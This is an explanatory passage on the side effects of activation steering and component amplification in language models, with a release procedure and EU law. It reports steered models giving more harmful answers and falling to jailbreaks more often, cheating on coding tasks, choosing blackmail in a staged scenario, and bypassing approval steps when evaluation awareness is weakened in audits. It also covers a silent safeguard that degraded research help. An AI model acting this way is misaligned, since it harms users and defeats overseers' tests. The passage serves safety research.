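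Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in harmful answers by only about 15% to 25%. If the overlap were the main cause, removing it should have eliminated most of the change. They suggest refusal may depend on more than one direction, and later layers may partly recreate the removed part.

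A vector that points clearly against the refusal direction is therefore good reason to expect less safe behavior, at least in models like these, but a similarity near zero is not evidence that the vector is safe.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method uses only ordinary responses from the unsteered model, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model, along with the judge's scores for them. It has three steps:

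1. For each target behaviour j, fit a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the activations at a layer four or five layers after the steering.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering would act.
3. Use W to estimate how the steering vector vᵢ for source i would change the later activations, then compare that change with the probe:

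predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

This formula can predict opposite signs because each behaviour has two different vectors, one for producing it and one for detecting it. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, and two behaviours have the following values.

| Behaviour | Steering vector v | Probe r |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.6) |

A's predicted effect on B is −0.3, and B's predicted effect on A is 0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, so a cosine check would predict no effect in either direction.

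The team tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects were not used to fit it. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for a new source, using the 37 to 46 targets that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
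| Same probes, applied after actually steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast is more accurate than the cosine but still far from the limit set by noise. Applying the probes to the actual change in activations after steering clearly improved the forecast only in Gemma-3-12B, so most of the error comes from the probes. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70, but this requires the measurements that forecasting is meant to avoid.

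### What the forecast misses

The study's most prominent result is that, for the tenth of effects the method predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether steering would raise or lower the target 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. But the cosine was right for 66% to 75% of the effects it flagged, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically clear. A more certain advantage of the method over the cosine is that it also covers behaviours that nobody can steer reliably, because it needs only a probe for the target.

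An accurate sign is also of little use if the forecast doesn't flag the effect. The forecast got the sign right at least 90% of the time for the large effects it flagged, but it flagged only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects. If a developer followed up the 100 largest predictions out of 1,000 possible side effects, they would find about 20 of the 100 largest effects, compared with 10 if they chose at random. Following up half of all possible effects would find 62% to 69% of the largest ones, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

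The size of an effect depends mostly on how sensitive the target is. Ranking targets by how much other sources had moved them was better than the forecast at identifying large effects. Of the top five targets in this ranking, 42% to 54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. The ranking requires a matrix of measured effects, so it is most useful to a team that plans many interventions on one model.

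The forecast also can't predict changes in behaviours outside its list of 67. The list doesn't include accuracy in mathematics or recall of facts, for example, and the prompts don't test resistance to deliberate attacks. The forecast is best used to decide which tests to run first, and a forecast of no effect isn't a reason to skip a test.

### A matching study of components

Ong and colleagues tested only steering vectors. A matching study of components would have a row for each component, or group of components, and would vary the gain on both sides of 1. It would need at least five other changes:

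- **Fewer rows.** Each row takes 1,920 responses. Testing all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B would take about 737,000, and testing every neuron in GPT-2 Medium would take nearly 190 million. Researchers would have to shortlist components, then add random ones for comparison.
- **A record of activity.** An empty cell could mean that the component is harmless or that the prompts never activated it.
- **Comparable strengths.** The study should report the relative size of each change and match the random controls by disruption.
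- **Separate settings for experts and layers.** A straight line doesn't suit router biases or repeated layers, because their effects come in steps.
- **More columns.** These should include the benchmarks in the capability budget, refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones.

The finding about opposite signs has no direct counterpart here. One can measure how amplifying a head affects brevity, but steering brevity has no single effect on the head to compare with it.

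The forecasting formula could be adapted by replacing the steering vector with the component's own output c, recorded on ordinary text:

predicted effect on j = (g − 1) · (average of W c) · rⱼ

Each layer would need its own W. The average could also hide effects that differ between prompts, and a linear map can't represent a router switching to a different expert. No one knows how accurate such forecasts would be.

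### Losses of safety behaviour

The side effect that has received the most attention is that models refuse harmful requests less often. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested steering for two ordinary purposes in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One vector made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured data format. The team then gave the models 400 harmful requests and had a classifier judge the answers.

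Steering Llama-3-8B for compliance raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was tiny, since refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2 to 0 out of 100. The increase in harmful answers was likely, because the vector discourages refusals in general. It is more surprising that steering Llama-2-7B to produce JSON raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%, while raising the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

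Steering also made the models more vulnerable to an automated attack that rewrites requests until the model complies. The attack's success rate in Llama-2-7B rose from 77% to 95% with compliance steering and to about 89% with JSON steering. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but the team tried them on only 50 requests, and some differences were just two or three answers.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) tested whether a steering direction must be related to safety to make a model give harmful answers. The study steered models along 1,000 random directions and, separately, 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, with 100 harmful requests for each. The judge model counted incoherent answers as safe, so they didn't inflate the rates of harmful answers below. With random directions, 17% of answers were harmful in Llama-3-8B and 10% in Qwen2.5-7B. With features, 11%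 were harmful in Llama-3.1-8B.

The feature test is the closest of these experiments to amplifying a component, because adding a feature's direction at high strength is almost the same as clamping the feature. On one harmful request, adding feature directions produced harmful answers 2 to 4 percentage points more often than adding random directions under the same conditions. However, a revised abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* lowers the range for random directions from 2–27% to 1–13% and describes the risk from features as comparable. A feature's interpretable, harmless-sounding label therefore doesn't protect against harmful answers, but the evidence that features are worse than random directions is weak.

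These results seem to conflict with Ong and colleagues' finding that random directions do almost nothing. Differences in strength may explain this. With the full set of harmful requests, Korznikov and colleagues added vectors 1.5 to 2 times as long as the typical activation. Ong and colleagues' control went well beyond their normal strengths, but in Gemma-3-4B, 7.5 times the most common setting of 0.02 is still only 15% of the typical length. The tests also measured different things, and an average score could change only slightly even if a few answers were harmful. Random directions may be nearly harmless at the strengths people ordinarily use, but that isn't a safe assumption for a strong clamp.

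### Effects on other safety behaviours

Refusal is only one part of safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 18 datasets. They steered to reduce hallucination and social bias, and also suppressed refusals as a test of robustness. They then measured everything they hadn't steered and summarised the changes as

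entanglement = √(average of the squared changes)

The entanglement formula gives extra weight to large changes. If one of four scores falls by 20 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 10 points. If all four fall by 5 points, it is 5 points, although the average fall is the same. The formula also counts improvements, so a high value means that steering changed the scores a lot, but not necessarily for the worse.

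Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, changed the most, and one score got worse by 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25 points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against answers that contradict a supplied text also weakened refusals, increased explicit bias and worsened moral judgement. Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

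### Where safety held

Steering can make a model more or less safe. In Li and colleagues' tests, some vectors raised the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points, while others lowered it by up to 50. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models safer, an effect that would be hard to predict from its name. Without an attack prompt, the change was usually less than 15 points in either direction.

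One of the vectors that made Qwen models more resistant to attacks also sharply increased their refusals of harmless requests. A vector that made the models less resistant reduced those refusals. Side effects like these don't show up in a test that uses only harmful requests, where a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Siu and colleagues also found that steering that reduced hallucination usually had few side effects. One method reduced hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B and improved some social behaviours. Even suppressing refusals had almost no effect on explicit bias or moral judgement in Qwen2.5-7B, although both got much worse in Llama-3.1-8B.

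A small test with no failures is limited evidence that failures are rare. If a steered model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, it could still give harmful answers to as many as 3% of similar requests, by the same calculation as for the 50-question tests of repeated layers.

### Mitigations

Siu and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any setting that changes next-token probabilities too much on harmless prompts. Without the filter, steering worked better on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Even with the filter, entanglement for social behaviours exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The filter also can't detect changes that appear only on other kinds of prompt.

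The same study also tested conditional steering, which acts only when the prompt's activations resemble a reference pattern. Compared with unfiltered steering, it generally reduced side effects while working about as well. It did worse for bias, where the test prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the condition triggered too often. It also failed to prevent the damage to refusals, bias and moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B.

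Other mitigations change the vector itself. Li and colleagues removed its overlap with the refusal direction, but this reduced the side effect only modestly. Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts in the data used to build the compliance vector, so that the vector would also carry information about safety. In a preliminary test, the new vector weakened refusals less than the original and kept the benefit on harmless requests.

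*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses optimisation to find a part of the steering vector that harms safety but contributes little to the intended effect, then removes it. Two constraints preserve the intended effect and limit mistaken refusals. This is more direct than removing one refusal direction chosen in advance, because it doesn't assume that all the harm lies along that direction.

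All of these tests used steering vectors. The same filter would work for a gain, since it only compares output probabilities. A gain could also depend on the prompt, as long as it isn't folded into the weights.

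## Deciding whether to deploy an intervention

A developer's published safety tests cover the model as released, with every gain at 1 and every layer in its usual place. Changing a gain or the route through the layers creates a different system, and the intervention is unverified until someone tests that system. Tests of the original Llama-2-7B, for example, could not have shown that steering it towards JSON would weaken its refusals.

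Developers treat their own products in a similar way. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states which one each test covers. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated its automated audit with the safeguards switched on, because they can hand a conversation to a less capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for that version reports that several scores got slightly worse. Those safeguards act outside the main model, whereas a gain changes the model's own computation.

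An intervention meant to make a model safer needs the same tests as any other. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that amplifying features linked to refusal reduced general capability, and argued that developers need to understand this trade-off before deploying the technique.

### Choosing between a prompt, amplification and fine-tuning

| | Prompt | Amplification | Fine-tuning |
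|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Quick to write, but adds tokens to every request | Access to the weights and a search for the component, then usually little per request | Training examples and a training run, then little or nothing per request |
| Undoing it | Delete the text | Remove the hook or reload the original file | Remove the adapter or reload the original file |
| What others can see | Readable text, if the operator shares it | A setting whose effect isn't obvious, or no sign at all once the gain is in the weights | Changed weights, whose effect nobody can read off |
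| Testing | The intended effect and the likeliest side effects | The full set of tests | The full set of tests |

Using a prompt requires less testing than amplifying a component because it leaves the weights and gains as they were when the developer tested the model, and those tests already covered many different prompts. Some testing is still needed, since Anthropic's early comparison found that prompts could have side effects similar to those of amplified features.

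Prompting should usually come first. It outperformed the other methods in AxBench, and it works on models whose weights aren't public. Its running cost can matter in a large service, since a 200-token instruction adds 200 million tokens per million requests, although caching can avoid some of the repeated computation.

Fine-tuning is the better choice when the model lacks the knowledge or skill it needs, because amplification can only change how the model uses what it already has. Goodfire, which offers feature steering to customers, gives the same advice in *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering*.

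Amplifying or suppressing a component makes sense when a prompt can't produce the effect. For example, suppressing planning experts shortened a model's reasoning more than asking it to be concise did. It also helps when a prompt would defeat the purpose, as when a tester brings up the subject of testing by telling a model to stop thinking about whether it is in a test.

Finding settings that work can be a large part of the work of deploying an intervention. The financial technology company Ramp built an interactive demonstration of steering on Gemma 3 27B. According to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering*, its engineers first struggled with an unstable 7-billion-parameter model, then tried 1,280 configurations of the larger one to choose layers and strengths.

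### A release procedure

1. Write down the purpose. This should include the behaviour to change, the inputs on which it should change, the capability budget and the results that would stop the release. It should also explain why a prompt isn't enough.
2. Freeze the configuration: the exact model file, the components, the operation and strength, the token positions, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the software that runs the model. A later change to any of these calls for new tests.
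3. Run the held-out tests, with the controls and the checks for capability loss described in "Setting the strength and testing the effect".
4. Repeat the safety tests on the complete system, and give the unmodified system the same prompts. Include harmful requests, attacks, harmless requests that look harmful, and long conversations. Side-effect forecasts can help decide which tests to run first.
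5. Rehearse switching the intervention off.
6. Run a limited trial. Assign a small share of users to the intervention at random, tell them about it, and keep the others on the unmodified model for comparison.
7. Monitor a random sample of responses from both groups, as well as complaints, and switch the intervention off if the results cross a limit set in step 1.

The rehearsal comes before the trial because setting the gain back to 1 doesn't remove every effect. While a model generates text, it stores keys and values for the tokens it has already processed. The keys and values from layers after the amplified component reflect the gain, and they stay in memory when the gain changes. Text generated during amplification also stays in the conversation and can keep a behaviour going, as the digits did after Athmaram and colleagues stopped steering.

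After turning an intervention off, operators should clear any values stored while it was active, restart open conversations and check that the output probabilities match the original model's on a fixed set of prompts. If the gain was applied to the weights, reloading the original file is safer than dividing by the gain, because rounding can leave small differences. These steps can't reverse actions the model has already taken, such as sending an email, so a trial should begin with tasks whose results people can undo.

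Monitoring should cover what the model does as well as how its answers read. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened a direction associated with desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model cheated more on coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, yet its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical. Checking whether the code solved the general problem could have caught those cases, which a monitor looking for agitated language would have missed.

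### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose an amplified model gives no harmful answers in 300 trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

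| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still compatible | Failures per million similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The true rate may be far below these limits, but the test can't show that.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If 300 prompts are rewordings of ten requests, they may provide little more evidence than ten prompts would. People who want a harmful answer can try repeatedly. If the intervention fails on 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

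Comparing the amplified model with the original takes more responses when failures are rare. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 23,500 responses from each model. This is one reason to run a trial on live traffic after the laboratory tests. A service that handles a million relevant requests a day could collect that many responses from 1% of its traffic in two or three days.

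A person or a classifier has to judge the responses from a trial with real users. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 10,000 responses with ten real failures will produce about 100 false alarms. People would have to review the flagged responses before concluding that the intervention had caused harm. The trial should exclude uses where one failure would do serious damage, because waiting for such a failure isn't acceptable.

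### Internal steering in developers' audits

Developers have published more about using internal steering to test models than about using it in products. One use is to check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test than it would in ordinary use. Auditors weaken internal directions associated with being tested and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes using this method with 14 directions. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The main test used 100 staged situations in which the model could misbehave.

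| Test | How often the unmodified model remarked that it might be in a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions with a direction weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged opportunities | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Weakening ten random features by the same amount produced no misaligned actions in the main test, which is evidence that the choice of features mattered. The new model's worst result was no higher than the rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the staged situations without steering. The smallest increases are uncertain, because zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

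Anthropic notes that it tuned the intervention strengths informally to get the largest visible effects without garbled text, and that the interventions may have somewhat damaged the model's reasoning. A direction might also combine awareness of being tested with something related to ethics, although the team thought its features and prompts made this less likely.

The June 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5 was less conclusive. The team weakened three directions across all layers, at a strength of 1% of the typical activation length, in 200 scenarios where the model was especially likely to mention being evaluated. Only one direction, associated with behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced such remarks and increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't check and in getting around approval steps. In the transcripts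 with the largest effects, the model often noted a relevant concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

The team also steered with five control directions made from neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Anthropic reports that the control directions' effects on misaligned behaviour were comparable to or smaller than those of the main direction. The increase is therefore hard to attribute entirely to reduced awareness of being tested. The result also suggests that a weak intervention with no apparent connection to safety can change a model's safety scores.

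Even a reliable increase in harmful behaviour would have more than one explanation. In Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, weakening evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two interpretations from the model's system card. Tests without the intervention may underestimate how often the model would help with misuse. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is right.

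Auditors can check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently during evaluations. If weakening such a model's awareness of being tested brings out the behaviour it was trained to show outside tests, auditors have more reason to trust the method on a model whose behaviour they don't know.

### Products and public incidents

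Golden Gate Claude is the clearest case of a company offering the public a model with an amplified component, but it was only a one-day demonstration. Ng's model with repeated layers was also public, and Goodfire reports that it has worked with customers on feature steering. None of these shows how an amplified component would perform over months of use in a large commercial service.

The closest commercial case is a safeguard described in the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The safeguard would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, without notifying users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage, which lists steering vectors, modified prompts and a form of fine-tuning as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

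Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic announced a change the next day. The revised safeguard passes such requests to an older Claude model and tells the user. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The passage doesn't establish which method was used on any particular request, so the episode isn't evidence about how well steering works in a product.

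A hidden safeguard may be harder to defeat, because someone who sees a warning can keep rewording a request until the warning disappears. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users can't report a mistaken restriction they don't know about, and researchers can't tell whether it affected their work. The same would be true if an operator amplified a component without telling users. I think operators should disclose at least that an intervention exists, its purpose and the kinds of request it affects, even if they keep the exact settings private.

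Users can also remain suspicious after an intervention ends. In November 2026, several users claimed that Claude was secretly sabotaging their projects, particularly in machine learning. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, links AI developers' low trust in Anthropic largely to the hidden safeguard in June. By November, the company was distributing Fable 5.2, whose abilities in some areas of AI research it had openly limited during training. Nobody has traced the claimed sabotage to steering or an amplified component, and Breunig warns that an apology from the model isn't evidence about what happened.

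There appear to be no public reports of incidents traced to component amplification. This is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because few deployments are known and investigators could easily miss a gain folded into the weights.

Laboratory effects are better established. Experiments have shown that steering can weaken refusals, and amplifying features has changed Claude's answers to political questions. In another of the experiments that The Decoder describes, an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs of a staged scenario, and strengthening the desperation direction raised that rate. A company might release an amplified model without noticing that its refusals have weakened, or someone might hide a harmful gain in a popular open model. Both are technically plausible and are reasons for testing, but neither is known to have happened.

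### Modified models under EU law

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they made the model, among other duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) set out when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider.

The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is judged case by case, but the Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵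 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

Amplification comes nowhere near either threshold. Take a search that generates 128,000 responses of 500 tokens each with a 12-billion-parameter model, at about two operations per parameter per token. Leaving out the prompts, it needs

128,000 × 500 × 2 × 12 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

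The lower threshold is more than 20,000 times as high, and most of this work isn't training anyway. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Someone who only changes a few gains is therefore unlikely to become a provider of a general-purpose model. Some doubt remains about an edit that uses almost no compute but greatly increases a model's risks, because the test is applied case by case.

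The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), later development by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company that amplifies a component in its own model can't treat the result as a separate model. A downstream modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification.

The AI Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to such a system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. Article 3's definition of the term doesn't mention compute and covers changes made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk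 systems or alter the system's intended purpose.

A single gain could meet this definition if it made the screening software less accurate or less robust. A provider who expects to adjust a gain could include the permitted range in the initial assessment and test the system across it, but the system would still have to remain compliant after any change within that range. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.
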